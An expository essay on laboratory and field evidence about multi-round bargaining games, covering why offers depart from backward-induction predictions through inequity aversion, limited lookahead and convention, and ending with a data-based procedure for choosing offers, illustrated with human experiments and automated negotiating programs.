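Offers in the first game fit the theory, but the change in offers between the first game and the second did not. The two games differed only in the opener's patience, which in theory should not matter, yet offers rose from about 12 dollars to about 15. A looser notion of bargaining strength does not explain the rise either, since the opener lost less by waiting in the second game and would seem to have had less reason to be generous. The last mover's position improved between the second game and the third, which should have raised offers by 6 dollars, but they fell slightly. Ochs and Roth found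 that the opener had an advantage whether or not the equilibrium predicted one.

### Refusing an offer and then asking for less

If both players follow the calculation in a game with a shrinking pie, the responder never refuses the first offer. In the laboratory, responders refused about one in six first offers.

Suppose Anna offers Ben 10 of the 30 dollars, and Ben's discount factor is 0.4. He refuses. The second pie is worth 12 to him, and he proposes to keep two thirds of it, which is worth 8, less than the 10 he turned down. If Ben only wants money, even a mistaken belief about how Anna would react can't explain this.

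Ochs and Roth found many such disadvantageous counterproposals in their own games and the same pattern in the data from earlier experiments. Falk tabulates the figures. For the one-round game, the last column counts refusals of a positive offer, because a responder who refuses gets nothing.

| Experiment | First offers | Refused | Refusals that left the responder asking for less |
|---|---|---|---|
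| Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze | 42 | 19% | 88% |
| Binmore, Shaked and Sutton | 81 | 15% | 75% |
| Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel | 165 | 14% | 65% |
| Ochs and Roth | 760 | 16% | 81% |

The refusal rate was nearly the same in all four experiments, although they used different pies and discount factors and their authors drew different conclusions. Even in Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's experiment, which gave the theory the most support, about nine of 81 responders refused an offer and then asked for less than they had been offered.

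### More than two rounds

In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986) first confirmed that players in a two-round game did not simply split the pie in half, then added rounds. In every game, most openers offered an amount equal to the second-round pie.

In a two-round game with pies of 100 and 40, Ben makes the last offer and can get 40 by waiting, so Anna should offer him 40 at the start. If there is a third round with a pie of 20, Anna makes the last offer. Ben would then have to offer her 20 of the 40 in round 2, which leaves him 20, so she should offer him only 20 in round 1. Openers like those in the experiment by Neelin and colleagues would still offer 40, as if the third round did not exist. Neelin and colleagues rejected both the theory and the even split as explanations, and thought that the regularity of their players'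 behaviour was perhaps their strongest result.

The two-round successes are weaker evidence that people work backwards from the deadline, because someone who merely offers the second pie makes the same offer in a two-round game. The 25 pence that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton observed could have come from either kind of player. Berninghaus and colleagues point out that openers hardly ever offer the second pie when it is more than half of the first, so the simple rule has limits too. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) also reports offers above the equilibrium in three-round games, averaging 2.11 dollars.

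### A direct test of the last offer

In all the games so far the pie shrinks, so the parties should settle at once, and the last offer matters only because they anticipate it. *Early or Late Conflict Settlement in a Variety of Games* (Anderhub, Güth and Marchand, 2002) also includes games in which the pie grows, so players who follow the calculation reach the last round.

The 70 participants, mostly economics and business students in Berlin, each played 48 games of three rounds. The games came in three cycles of 16, with a randomly chosen partner each time. Players kept the same role throughout. The opener proposed in rounds 1 and 3, and so was also the last mover. The players divided points, and 20 points were worth one mark.

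The central game had three rounds, with pies of 10, 20 and 30 points. In round 3 the last mover can offer one point and keep 29. Neither earlier pie is large enough to give her that much, so she should refuse everything in round 2 and wait. In this game the players only have to recognise that an ultimatum game over the largest pie is coming, without reasoning back through a chain of offers.

Players usually waited for the last round, and 178 of the 210 plays of this game ended in a deal in round 3. But the last movers asked for only 16.2 of the 30 points on average. Responders refused 14 of the 192 offers made in round 3, and each refusal destroyed all 30 points. By the third cycle, last movers earned on average 49 percent of the largest pie and the other players 43 percent. Players lost the remaining 8 percent through last-round refusals and early deals.

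The other three pie sequences put the largest pie in different places. The next table gives points per game, with the last mover's first.

| Pies in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Predicted payoffs | Average payoffs | Predicted round of agreement | Deals in that round, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 19 and 11 | 14.0 and 12.8 | 1 | 167 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 29 and 1 | 14.3 and 12.6 | 3 | 178 |
| 10, 25, 10 | 10 and 15 | 10.3 and 12.4 | 2 | 184 |
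| 25, 10, 25 | 24 and 1 | 11.9 and 10.0 | 1 or 3 | 184 |

The calculation predicts the timing of deals well, but it does much worse on how players divide the pie. In every game, about four fifths of the plays or more ended in a deal in the predicted round, which was always a round with the largest pie. In the first two games the largest pie is 30, and moving it from the first round to the last should raise the last mover's payoff by 10 points, but the payoff rose by 0.3.

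In the third game, the last mover got 10.3 points, close to the predicted 10. But a cruder rule explains this result just as well. In all four games, whoever proposed when the pie was largest got between 52 and 54 percent of the average deal. In the third game that was the second player, whom the calculation also favours.

In the fourth game the opener is also the last mover and can propose how to divide 25 points in both round 1 and round 3. The second player should get a single point in either round. Second players refused half of the first offers but gained almost nothing by it on average, since openers asked for 14.3 points in round 1 and 14.0 in round 3. Refusing was also risky, because a quarter of the 106 plays that continued past round 1 ended with no deal. Nobody settled in round 2, when the pie was 10 points.

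While the pie was still growing, players made offers that nobody was likely to accept. In the game with pies of 10, 20 and 30, openers asked for 80 percent of the first pie, second players for 66 percent of the second, and last movers for 54 percent of the third. Anderhub and colleagues read the stingy early offers as a signal to wait for the larger pie. That seems right, because the players who made them demanded a smaller share once the larger pie arrived.

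### When any offer could be the last one

In half of the games, the proposer in round 1 or 2 could become the last mover by declaring an offer final. If the responder refused it, the game ended and both players got nothing.

According to the calculation, the opener should use this power at once, in every game. With pies of 10, 20 and 30 the result is very wasteful:

- In round 3 the opener would keep 29.
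- In round 2 the second player can prevent this by making a final offer of one point, which the opener would accept, and keeping 19.
- In round 1 the opener therefore expects only one point from waiting. She makes a final offer of one point herself, and keeps 9.

The parties would settle for a pie of 10 when they could have had 30, because neither could trust the other to wait.

| Pies in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Predicted payoffs with the option | Average payoffs with the option | No deal without the option, out of 210 | No deal with the option, out of 210 |
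|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 29 and 1 | 13.8 and 11.7 | 9 | 28 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 9 and 1 | 12.0 and 10.5 | 14 | 40 |
| 10, 25, 10 | 9 and 1 | 8.8 and 11.2 | 8 | 34 |
| 25, 10, 25 | 24 and 1 | 10.8 and 8.8 | 26 | 45 |

In the game with the growing pie, openers declared only 2 percent of their first offers final, and 144 of the 210 plays ended in a deal to split the full 30 points. Both players earned more than the calculation predicts.

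Proposers used the option to declare an offer final mainly when the pie was largest. They declared 70 percent of first offers final when the pies were 30, 20 and 10, and 69 percent of round 2 offers when the pies were 10, 25 and 10. They did not demand much more when they had the option. In the game with pies of 30, 20 and 10, the average opening demand was 16.9 points with the option and 16.5 without it, compared with a prediction of 29. Anderhub and colleagues conclude that game theory largely overrates this kind of commitment power.

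The option raised the number of plays that ended without a deal from 57 to 147 out of 840, because a refusal that would otherwise have led to a counteroffer now ended the game. Both players earned less on average in all four games than they did without the option. Players recovered some of this loss with practice, and openers' average earnings in games with the option rose from 38 percent of the largest pie in the first cycle to 44 percent in the third.

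### How far the divisions moved

Several of these experiments changed the last mover's position while keeping everything else similar, so one can compare the predicted change in the last mover's share with the actual change. For Güth and Tietz, the share is what the opener offered the last mover. For Anderhub and colleagues, it is what last movers earned in the games without the option, as a fraction of the largest pie.

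| What changed | Predicted change, in percentage points | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Güth and Tietz: second pie 90% of the first instead of 10%, first play | +80 | +6 |
| The same, second play | +80 | +8 |
| Anderhub and colleagues: pies of 10, 20, 30 instead of 30, 20, 10 | +33 | +1 |
| Anderhub and colleagues: pies of 25, 10, 25 instead of 10, 25, 10 | +56 | +6 |

The changes all go in the predicted direction, but none is much more than a tenth of the predicted size. The reverse ultimatum game of Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth fits the same pattern. In the Ochs and Roth games with a patient opener, the change did not even go in the predicted direction.

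The prediction is close to what people did only in games where it gives the weaker party at least a quarter of the pie: the second play of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, the first of the four Ochs and Roth games, and the game with a pie of 25 in the middle round. It has never been close where it gives the last mover nearly everything. Even the successes are weak evidence of backward induction, because a simple rule of offering the value of the second pie, or slightly less than half, would have predicted the offers about as well in each of those games.

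### Small stakes and few repetitions

The largest pie in the Berlin games was worth 1.50 marks. A last mover who asked for 29 points instead of 16 stood to gain 65 pfennigs, and a responder who turned down a single point would have lost five. Being fair or rejecting a low offer out of pride therefore cost players very little. Nobody tried the predicted division, which would have left the second player with one point, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a responder would refuse 1 percent of something valuable.

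Most of the evidence on higher stakes comes from one-round games. Falk lists three experiments that used more than one size of pie.

| Place | Pie | Offers of 40 to 50 percent | Very low offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 40,000 rupiah | 66% | 0% |
| Indonesia | 200,000 rupiah | 57% | 5% |
| United States | $10 | 83% | 0% |
| United States | $100 | 74% | 4% |
| Slovakia | 60 crowns | 75% | 0.4% |
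| Slovakia | 1,500 crowns | 69% | 8% |

A very low offer is one below 20 percent, or below 25 percent in Slovakia. The larger Indonesian pie was worth about 100 dollars, or nearly two months of the country's average income per person at the time. In each pair, higher stakes made near-even offers somewhat rarer and very low ones somewhat more common, though Falk's summary of the Indonesian games is that offers moved closer to an even split as the stakes rose. Responders in the American games refused as much as 30 dollars out of 100. If higher stakes do move people towards the prediction, they do so slowly, since fewer than a tenth of offers were very low even when the pie was 25 times as large.

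The effect of repetition is harder to judge. Anderhub and colleagues' participants each played any one game only six times, and in the games without the option average earnings hardly changed between the first cycle and the third. After ten plays of the ultimatum game in four countries, the most common offer was half the pie in the United States and Slovenia, and 40 to 45 percent in Japan and Israel. Ten plays may be too few to change behavior much. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues compare the ultimatum game with the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other. About half of inexperienced players betray, and more than 90 percent do so after ten games against new opponents. The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria, and players who start near one of them have little reason to move.

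In one computer simulation, two large populations of players adjust their behaviour according to how much money it earns them. Offers start at about 33 dollars out of 40 and barely change for some 6,000 repetitions. Within a few hundred more, they fall to 10 dollars, which is still far above the predicted one dollar. Changing the random disturbances in the simulation changes where the offers end up. People's failure to learn the predicted offer over six or ten plays therefore does not prove that they never would, but the simulation is not evidence that they would, and nobody negotiates 6,000 times over the same kind of pie.

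## Why people depart from the calculation: dislike of unequal shares or failure to look ahead

Openers who offer 40 percent when the calculation predicts 10 may work through the game correctly but care about how the shares compare as well as about the money. Or they may care only about money but never work back from the last round. If the first explanation is right, we can change the payoffs and rerun the calculation, but this will not help if the second is right, because players skip the steps that the method relies on.

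### Putting the dislike of unequal shares into the calculation

Zwick and Mak name six models of people who dislike unequal shares. One of the best known comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. It has separate weights for being behind and being ahead:

- A party who gets less than the other has a payoff of own money − α × (the other's money − own money).
- A party who gets more has a payoff of own money − β × (own money − the other's money).

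Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being behind (weight α) at least as much as being ahead (weight β). Osborne's version of the ultimatum game uses a single weight for both. A responder who gets a low last offer is behind, so only α matters. The smallest share the responder will accept is α/(1 + 2α), or a quarter when α is 0.5, the same as in Osborne's version with α as the weight.

Now take a two-round game in which the pie falls from 1 to 0.8, Ben makes the last offer, and both parties have an α of 0.5 and a β of zero.

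- Round 2: Anna refuses anything under a quarter of 0.8, so Ben offers her 0.2 and keeps 0.6.
- Round 1: Ben can get 0.6 by refusing, so Anna offers him 0.6 and keeps 0.4.

Ben gets 0.6 instead of the 0.8 he would get if both cared only about money. Because Anna dislikes being behind him, her 0.4 is worth only 0.3 to her. She still prefers this to the round 2 division, which is worth zero to her, so they agree at once, as before. A stronger dislike of being behind reduces the last mover's share further.

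| α of both parties | Smallest share Anna accepts in round 2 | Ben keeps in round 2 | Anna's offer to Ben in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 0.48 | 0.496 |

In the bottom row Ben holds out for slightly more than 0.48. That amount would put him ahead of Anna in round 2 but behind her in round 1. The proposer therefore has to match what the next round is worth to the responder, including the comparison of shares, and this may take a different amount of money than the responder would receive in that round.

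A mild dislike of being ahead reduces the last mover's share a little more. If Ben's β is 0.2, he accepts 0.533 in round 1 rather than wait for 0.6, because waiting would put him much further ahead of Anna.

### Where this explanation works and where it fails

The Fehr–Schmidt payoff easily explains why responders refuse an offer and then ask for less than they were offered. When Ben turned down 10 of 30 dollars and then asked for 8 of the remaining 12, he rejected a split that left him 10 behind and proposed one that put him 4 ahead. If his β is zero, he prefers the 8 whenever his α is above 0.2.

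Dislike of unequal shares also explains why openers in a strong position offer more than the calculation predicts. In Güth and Tietz's game with a second pie worth 10 percent of the first, an α of 0.5, where α is the weight a player puts on getting less than the other, raises the predicted offer from 10 to 29 percent. That is between the average offers in the two plays of the game.

In their other game, the second pie was worth 90 percent of the first, so the last mover had the advantage. An α of 0.5 lowers the predicted offer from 90 percent to 68 percent, but openers offered less than half on average in both plays. With a β of zero, no value of α brings the prediction noticeably below half. So the dislike of being behind can't explain why openers kept more than half, or why many responders accepted. An opener who ignored round 2 and treated round 1 as an ultimatum game would make much the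 same offer in both games.

The clearest evidence that people dislike unequal shares comes from games without a deadline. Zwick and Mak describe an experiment in which Weg and Zwick had pairs of players divide 20 dollars. Each round of bargaining cost one player 10 cents and the other 2 dollars. In theory, the player with the lower cost gets the full 20 dollars when making the first offer. In half the games, either player could also quit, in which case neither got a share and both still bore the costs they had already run up. A player who cares only about money would never quit, so the option should make no difference.

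When the low-cost player made the first offer and had played that role twice before, that player got at least 80 percent of the pie in 59 percent of the games without the option to quit, and in none of the games with it. The high-cost players quit in only four of 108 games, but the possibility was enough to make their opponents ask for less. Both versions require the same amount of looking ahead, but only the option to quit lets a resentful player destroy the other's share. In a game with a deadline, the responder in the last round can always do this.

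### What failing to look ahead predicts

Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, sorts players of a three-round game by how far ahead they look. Some treat the first round as an ultimatum game. Others look one round ahead and ignore the third. The rest look two rounds ahead, which is enough for backward induction in this game.

To choose an offer by looking one round ahead, the opener also has to predict how the second pie would be divided. Suppose the pies are $5.00, $2.50 and $1.25. An opener who expects the other party to take the whole second pie offers $2.50, as most openers did in the experiment by Neelin and colleagues. An opener who expects an even split of the second pie offers $1.25. Berninghaus and colleagues list this even-split rule among those that Johnson and colleagues considered, along with offering 40 percent of the first pie.

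The firmer prediction is that when the last pie changes, players who dislike unequal shares but calculate correctly will adjust their offers, while players who ignore the last round will not.

In a single game, the two explanations can predict the same offer. With those three pies, the equilibrium offer for players who care only about money is the second pie minus the third, or 1.25 dollars. If both players have an α of 0.5 and a β of zero, the calculation changes as follows:

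- Round 3: Ben refuses anything under 0.31, so Anna keeps 0.94.
- Round 2: Ben has to make Anna as well off as she would be with that 0.94. He offers 1.09, because being behind him reduces its value to her. He keeps 1.41.
- Round 1: Anna has to make Ben as well off as he would be with 1.41. She offers 1.95, because he would now be behind her.

With an α of 0.92, the opening offer is 2.11 dollars, the same as the average offer that Johnson and colleagues observed in this game. That average could have come from perfect reasoners who dislike being behind, or from people who ignored the later rounds and offered a little over 40 percent of the first pie.

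### Recording which pies players looked at

Johnson and colleagues separated the two explanations by recording what players looked at before they decided. Camerer and Johnson (1993) had already studied the same game with the same kind of software in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*. The screen showed the three rounds in order but hid the size of each pie behind a box. Players could open a box by moving the cursor onto it, as often as they liked and at no cost, but only one at a time.

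*Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (Crawford, 2006) reports that players met a different, anonymous partner in each game and could not write anything down. The pies were close to 5.00, 2.50 and 1.25 dollars but varied slightly, so that players could not rely on remembering them.

To work out the equilibrium offer, a player must know the sizes of the second and third pies. This includes players who dislike unequal shares, since the calculation in the last section started from the third pie. A player who makes the first offer without ever opening the box that shows the third pie's size cannot be using backward induction, whatever they care about.

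Ten percent of the players never opened the third box, and 19 percent never opened the second. Crawford reports that players spent most of their time on the first pie.

| Pie | Share of looking time | Does a player who cares only about money need it to work out the opening offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, $5.00 | 60–75% | No, as long as it is large enough |
| Round 2, $2.50 | 20–30% | Yes |
| Round 3, $1.25 | 5–10% | Yes |

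Players also tended to look from earlier rounds to later ones, whereas backward induction starts from the last round. Those who looked at the later pies more often, or looked backwards through the rounds more often, made and accepted offers slightly closer to the equilibrium, but the link was weak.

Both explanations fit the long time players spend looking at the first pie. A player who dislikes unequal shares needs to know its size to judge how unequal an offer is, and a player who thinks only about the present round needs no other information. Players' neglect of the third pie is harder to reconcile with full calculation.

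The order in which a player opens the boxes is weaker evidence than a box that stays closed, because a player could open them in any order, memorise the three numbers and do the calculation afterwards. Crawford grants this, but argues that people mostly use such a screen as a calculating aid and look up two amounts one after the other when they want to compare them. Johnson and colleagues tested the point by teaching some players backward induction without telling them where to look. Those players then opened the boxes in roughly the order the method suggests, from the last round to the first.

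### Robots and lessons

Players in the ordinary version of the game may have offered more than 1.25 dollars because they wanted to be fair, feared that a resentful partner would refuse, or did not know how to work out the equilibrium offer. Johnson and colleagues removed some of these reasons in turn.

Johnson and colleagues first had people bargain with a computer and told them that it would play the equilibrium strategy. A computer wouldn't refuse a small share out of resentment, and most people feel no duty to be fair to one. If players could do the calculation and had offered more only out of fairness or fear of refusal, they should now have offered 1.25. They offered 1.84 on average.

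After four games against robots, the same people had a lesson in backward induction and then played more games against robots. Their average offer fell to 1.22. In another version, people who had taken the lesson bargained with people who had not.

| Who bargained | Average offer | Distance from the equilibrium offer of $1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, neither taught | $2.11 | $0.86 above |
| A person and a robot, before the lesson | $1.84 | $0.59 above |
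| A person and a robot, after the lesson | $1.22 | $0.03 below |
| Taught and untaught people together | About halfway between $1.25 and $2.11 | About $0.43 above |

Replacing a person with a robot lowered the average offer by 27 cents, and the lesson lowered it by another 62. Johnson and colleagues therefore attributed most of the departure from equilibrium to limited calculation and some of it to fairness. They later concluded that theories that only add a dislike of inequality to the payoffs cannot explain the results, because such theories predict equilibrium offers to robots.

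Crawford's slides divide the departure about equally between cognitive limits and the wish to punish unfair offers, but the split depends on which cause we remove first. Replacing human partners with the robot first removes only about a third of the gap, the part due to fairness and fear of refusal. Giving the lesson first, while keeping human partners, closes half the gap. The second comparison is less clean because some of those players had not had the lesson, but it suggests that the two causes overlap and that a precise division between them would mean little.

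The 43 cents that remained among people need not reflect generosity. A player who knows the equilibrium offer is $1.25 has good reason to offer an untaught responder more, since the responder may refuse that amount. The untaught players also made offers of their own.

The robot treatment removes fairness only if people don't think of the experimenter, who keeps whatever the robot earns, as the other party. It also removes any doubt about whether the opponent will reason well, so the 27 cents cannot be credited to fairness alone. The 62 cents are easier to interpret because the opponent was the same before and after the lesson. Practice may have helped, but Crawford notes that the players' search patterns had changed little before the lesson.

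### The same last round, alone and inside a longer game

Backward induction relies on two assumptions, which Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues (2002) tested separately. Subgame consistency means that people play the later part of a game the same way whether they meet it alone or inside a longer game. Truncation consistency means that replacing the later part with the payoffs it would have produced doesn't change how people play the earlier part.

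Suppose the bicycle negotiation had only two rounds, with pies of 100 and 80, and Ben made the last offer. Suppose also that when people play an ultimatum game over 80 by itself, the proposer usually gets 48 and the responder 32. Under subgame consistency, Ben and Anna should divide the 80 the same way if they reach round 2. Under truncation consistency, Anna's opening offer and Ben's reply to it should not change if we replace round 2 with a rule that pays Ben 48 and Anna 32 whenever he refuses.

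People who dislike unequal shares should pass both tests, however strong their dislike, as long as they care only about the final division, so the tests don't require an estimate of α. Binmore and colleagues compared two-round games with one-round games that had various payoffs for refusing an offer, and found systematic violations of both kinds of consistency.

Players may violate subgame consistency for reasons other than a failure to look ahead. Ben may be angry about Anna's first offer, and so demand more in round 2 than he would in a fresh game. Responders who refuse a first offer are also likely to be more stubborn than average, and Anna may take this into account. A violation of truncation consistency is closer to direct evidence of a failure to look ahead, because the shortened game gives players the result they would otherwise have to work out. But it could also arise because players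 are unsure how their partner would behave in round 2, and fixed payoffs remove that uncertainty.

Berninghaus and colleagues found that how much players look ahead depends on the length of the game. Their 248 participants played games of two, three, four and five rounds, in that order. Before the first offer, players could buy information about the size of each later pie and the chance of reaching it, at one point per item. Openers offered an average of between 43 and 45 of the 100 points in all four games, although the calculation gives 36 for the shortest game and about 25 for the others.

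About a third of the participants split the pie evenly whatever the length of the game. Most of the others reasoned backward in the two-round game if the result was socially acceptable. With three rounds they reasoned forward from the first round instead, and with four or five they split the pie evenly without considering how the game would end. Everyone played the games in the same order, though, so boredom or earlier refusals may explain part of the change.

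### Expectations that settle into a convention

Players who neither dislike unequal shares nor fail to look ahead may still agree to roughly equal deals if they expect each other to insist on them. Carpenter (2003), in *Bargaining Outcomes as the Result of Coordinated Expectations*, starts from the idea that two bargainers are unlikely to agree at first about what a normal division is. Over repeated play, their expectations adjust and settle on a convention. Carpenter models this as a Markov process, in which the players' next expectations depend only on their current ones, and reports that the model predicts their behaviour quite closely.

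The threat to refuse a small positive offer sustains the convention, although backward induction treats that threat as not credible. If Ben refuses 20 and Anna has learned to expect this, she does best to offer him 40, even if she understands the calculation perfectly and has no interest in fairness. This leaves open why Ben would refuse 39. A dislike of getting less than Anna would explain it, and so would a habit of refusing such offers without working out how much he loses.

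Zwick and Mak cite Carpenter's work in arguing that apparent fairness can be strategic. They also describe a later experiment, from 2007, in which Binmore and other researchers trained players against robots. Some robots moved towards an equal split and others towards a more efficient outcome. When the players then bargained with each other, they began with the division they had learned and gradually moved to a Nash equilibrium of the game. The training would have mattered less if the players had a strong, fixed taste for equal shares.

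This account helps explain why offers among taught and untaught people ended up halfway. Knowing the equilibrium helps a player little if their partners have settled on something else, so the taught players had a reason to move towards the convention. The account also predicts that separate groups could settle on different divisions of the same pie. The other two explanations predict this only if the groups differ in their tastes or in how well they reason.

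### A high-stakes game with nothing to share

Small stakes might explain why laboratory players don't look ahead. In *High-stakes failures of backward induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2026) tested this with the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Three contestants take turns to spin a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 up to 100. Each may spin once or twice, and the score is the sum of the spins. Whoever gets closest to 100 without going over reaches a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars.

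Backward induction gives the best rule for each contestant. The last one tries to beat the best score so far. The second should stop at 60 or more if that beats the first contestant's score. The first has to beat two people, so should stop only at 70 or more.

Klein Teeselink and colleagues analysed 10,071 plays from more than 40 years of the show. Most decisions were easy, and contestants got well over 90 percent of them right. When the first spin was close to the stopping point, the first contestant chose correctly 73 percent of the time and the second 80 percent.

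In the close cases, the first contestant should have spun again about half the time but did so only 23 percent of the time. Almost all of the first contestant's errors came from stopping too early, at 60 or 65. For a prize package worth 30,000 dollars, stopping at 60 reduces expected winnings by about 1,200 dollars. The second contestant's errors went in both directions.

A contestant who treats the next player as the last would make the first contestant's mistake, because beating one person takes a lower score than beating two. The second contestant cannot make this mistake, because the next player really is the last. In the best-fitting model, 41 percent of decisions came from this short-sightedness, and all contestants also made random errors. The estimate ranged from 32 to 50 percent under other assumptions about risk and the value of the prizes.

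In *To Spin or Not to Spin?*, an earlier study of the same game, Tenorio and Cason suggested another cause, that contestants may prefer being beaten by someone else to knocking themselves out by spinning past 100. This preference would make the second contestant stop too early as well, but the larger sample shows little sign of that. Tenorio and Cason also compared the show with laboratory plays and found that the pattern of mistakes depended little on the stakes.

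Fairness plays no part in the television game, since nobody divides anything, nobody can refuse, and one contestant wins. The game is therefore good evidence that people ignore later rounds even when doing so costs them over a thousand dollars. But the 41 percent figure doesn't carry over to bargaining. Contestants had to judge probabilities on the spot, whereas an opener in a three-round negotiation only has to subtract one pie from another. Contestants also had no partner whose earlier offers might suggest what to expect.

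The estimated share of contestants' decisions that were short-sighted fell from 65 percent in the earliest quarter of the sample to 18 percent in the latest. Contestants could not practise on the show but could watch it, whereas few negotiators have decades of recorded examples of the same game to study.

*A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* describes similar learning. Its players start out looking only a few steps ahead and use past plays to revise their guesses about how others reason. The model fits departures from backward induction in two bargaining experiments, and with enough repetition its players always reach the equilibrium. But real bargaining must involve more than learning to look ahead, because in Güth and Tietz's game with the small second pie, experienced openers moved away from the predicted offer.

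## Choosing offers against opponents who do not follow the calculation

To choose an offer, Anna needs to know how likely Ben is to accept each offer she could make, which she can often estimate from how similar people have replied before. She does not need to know whether he refuses low offers out of resentment, habit or a failure to look ahead. Backward induction assumes that a responder accepts anything above the continuation value and refuses anything below it. If Anna replaces that assumption with estimated chances of acceptance, the rest of the method still works.

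### The procedure

1. Find out which round is the last and who proposes in it. Rely on the rules or the contract, not on a party's word that an offer is final.
2. Compute the equilibrium offer in the usual way. It shows which side the deadline favours and what an opponent who reasons perfectly would hold out for.
3. For each size of offer x, estimate the chance a(x) that the responder accepts it.
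4. Find the offer with the highest expected payoff in the last round.
5. Go back one round at a time, using the expected payoffs from the round after, until you reach the current round.

The expected payoff from offering x is

a(x) × (pie − x) + (1 − a(x)) × C

where C is the proposer's continuation value. In the last round, C is the walk-away payoff. In an earlier round the other party proposes next, so C depends on a forecast of that party's offers and on the best reply to each, reduced for delay and for any risk that the talks break down.

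*A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2011) describes a program of this kind that bargained with people. Each player needed coloured chips to reach a square on a board, and the other player held some of them. Players could first reveal their goals, and then each could make one offer. The program learned from games between people how the chance of acceptance depended on the responder's gain, the gap between the two players' gains and the earlier offers. When responding to the first offer, it accepted only if the offer was worth more to it than its own best counteroffer. It scored higher than both people and a program that played the equilibrium.

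Kraus (2016), in *Human-Agent Decision-making*, explains why the equilibrium program did badly. Its last-round offers were very selfish, and people refused most of them. People accepted most of its first-round offers, but these were very generous, as the calculation requires when the other party moves last, so the program gained little. In an earlier experiment about a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, a program that followed its equilibrium strategy never changed its proposals. This frustrated the people facing it, and the talks often ended without a deal.

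Estimating which offers the other side will accept does not have to hurt them. According to *A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games* (2014), the journal version of the work by Peled and colleagues, people also did better when they bargained with the learning program than with other people.

### Two to five rounds with 248 people

The experiment by Berninghaus and colleagues provides enough figures to work through the procedure. Their 248 participants switched roles after each game, and each of the four games produced 124 first offers. The pie in round 1 was always 100 points, worth 5 euros, and the talks could end at random after any refusal.

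| Rounds allowed | Equilibrium first offer | Mean first offer | First offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 44.2 | 78% |
| 3 | 24 | 45.0 | 79% |
| 4 | 24 | 43.3 | 78% |
| 5 | 25.5 | 44.8 | 83% |

We can pool the four games to estimate the chances of acceptance. Responders who refused faced similar prospects in all four, because the second pie, multiplied by the chance of reaching it, was worth between 34 and 37 in each.

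In the two-round game, if Ben refuses Anna's offer, there is a 60 percent chance of a second round, in which he proposes how to split a pie of 60. If people treat a share of the second pie as they treat the same share of the first, Ben's best offer to Anna is 45 percent of the 60, or 27. She would accept, because she gets nothing by refusing, so her continuation value in round 1 is 0.6 × 27, or about 16.

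The table shows Anna's expected payoff from making the lowest offer in each range. Each range excludes its upper end.

| Offer to the responder | Offers made | Accepted | Anna's payoff, counting round 1 deals only | Anna's payoff, with 16 after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 9 | 0% | 0 | 16 |
| 20 to 25 | 8 | 0% | 0 | 16 |
| 25 to 30 | 6 | 33% | 25 | 36 |
| 30 to 35 | 32 | 44% | 31 | 40 |
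| 35 to 40 | 37 | 51% | 33 | 41 |
| 40 to 45 | 142 | 73% | 44 | 48 |
| 45 to 50 | 80 | 93% | 51 | 52 |
| 50 | 147 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Above 50 | 35 | 100% | Below 50 | Below 50 |

Anna's best offer is 45. If she raises her offer from 40 to 45, she gets 5 less in the 73 percent of cases where Ben would have accepted 40, an average loss of 3.7. But another 19 percent of responders accept, and she gets 39 more from each of them than from a refusal, which adds about 7.5 on average. The equilibrium offer of 36 would bring her about 41 on average, compared with the calculated 64.

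Berninghaus and colleagues conclude that first offers below 45 are not profitable. Their estimate counts only deals in round 1, which makes low offers look worse than they are, but adding the value of a second round does not change the result. Anna would do better offering 40 than 45 only if she expected more than 36 after a refusal, which is about as much as the whole second pie was worth.

Offers of 45 and 50 earn Anna about the same. Offers just under half earned slightly more than offers of an even split in the games of two and four rounds, and slightly less in the other two. Offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much, since an offer of 35 earns Anna about 11 less than an offer of 45.

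The figures for low offers rest on few cases. Only 23 of the 496 first offers were below 30, and only six were between 25 and 30, the range that includes the equilibrium offer for the five-round game. Two of the six responders accepted, but six cases are too few to conclude much from on their own. Still, Anna would do better offering 25 than 45 only if Ben accepted 25 almost two times in three. That is unlikely, because only 44 percent of responders accepted the larger offers between 30 and 35.

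The responders' refusals also had little to do with what they could expect from continuing. Chance ended the talks after about half of the refusals in round 1. When the talks continued, in about a third of all counteroffers the player asked for less than they had just turned down. This is a good reason to estimate replies from data rather than deduce them from the size of the next pie.

### A program that conceded too early

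The same procedure can lead to quite different offers when the opponents are programs. *GLEE* (2024) presents a set of economic games that language models and people can play by exchanging offers and messages. One is a bargaining game that follows Rubinstein's, and another is a price negotiation between a buyer and a seller over one indivisible good. In the GLEE Competition, held in August 2026, entrants' programs played live against each other and against people.

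*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes an entry that chose its moves by fixed rules, without a language model. When the horizon was known, it worked out the equilibrium shares with Ståhl's recursion, the backward calculation used in the earlier examples. Otherwise, it used the Rubinstein share.

The largest error in the program's design was relying on equilibrium shares when the opponent was the last mover. The opener's equilibrium share can then fall below half, as in the earlier ten-round game, so the first version opened by asking for less than half. Most players in such games settle near an even split, so the program was giving away value that its opponents would not have insisted on. The final version never opened with a demand below half, and in most games it asked for at least 52 percent.

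In the experiment with 248 people, the equilibrium favoured the opener, and an opener who followed it would have had too many offers refused. In the competition, the equilibrium sometimes favoured the other side, and an opener who followed it conceded too much. Both errors occur because equilibrium shares are more extreme than the divisions players expect.

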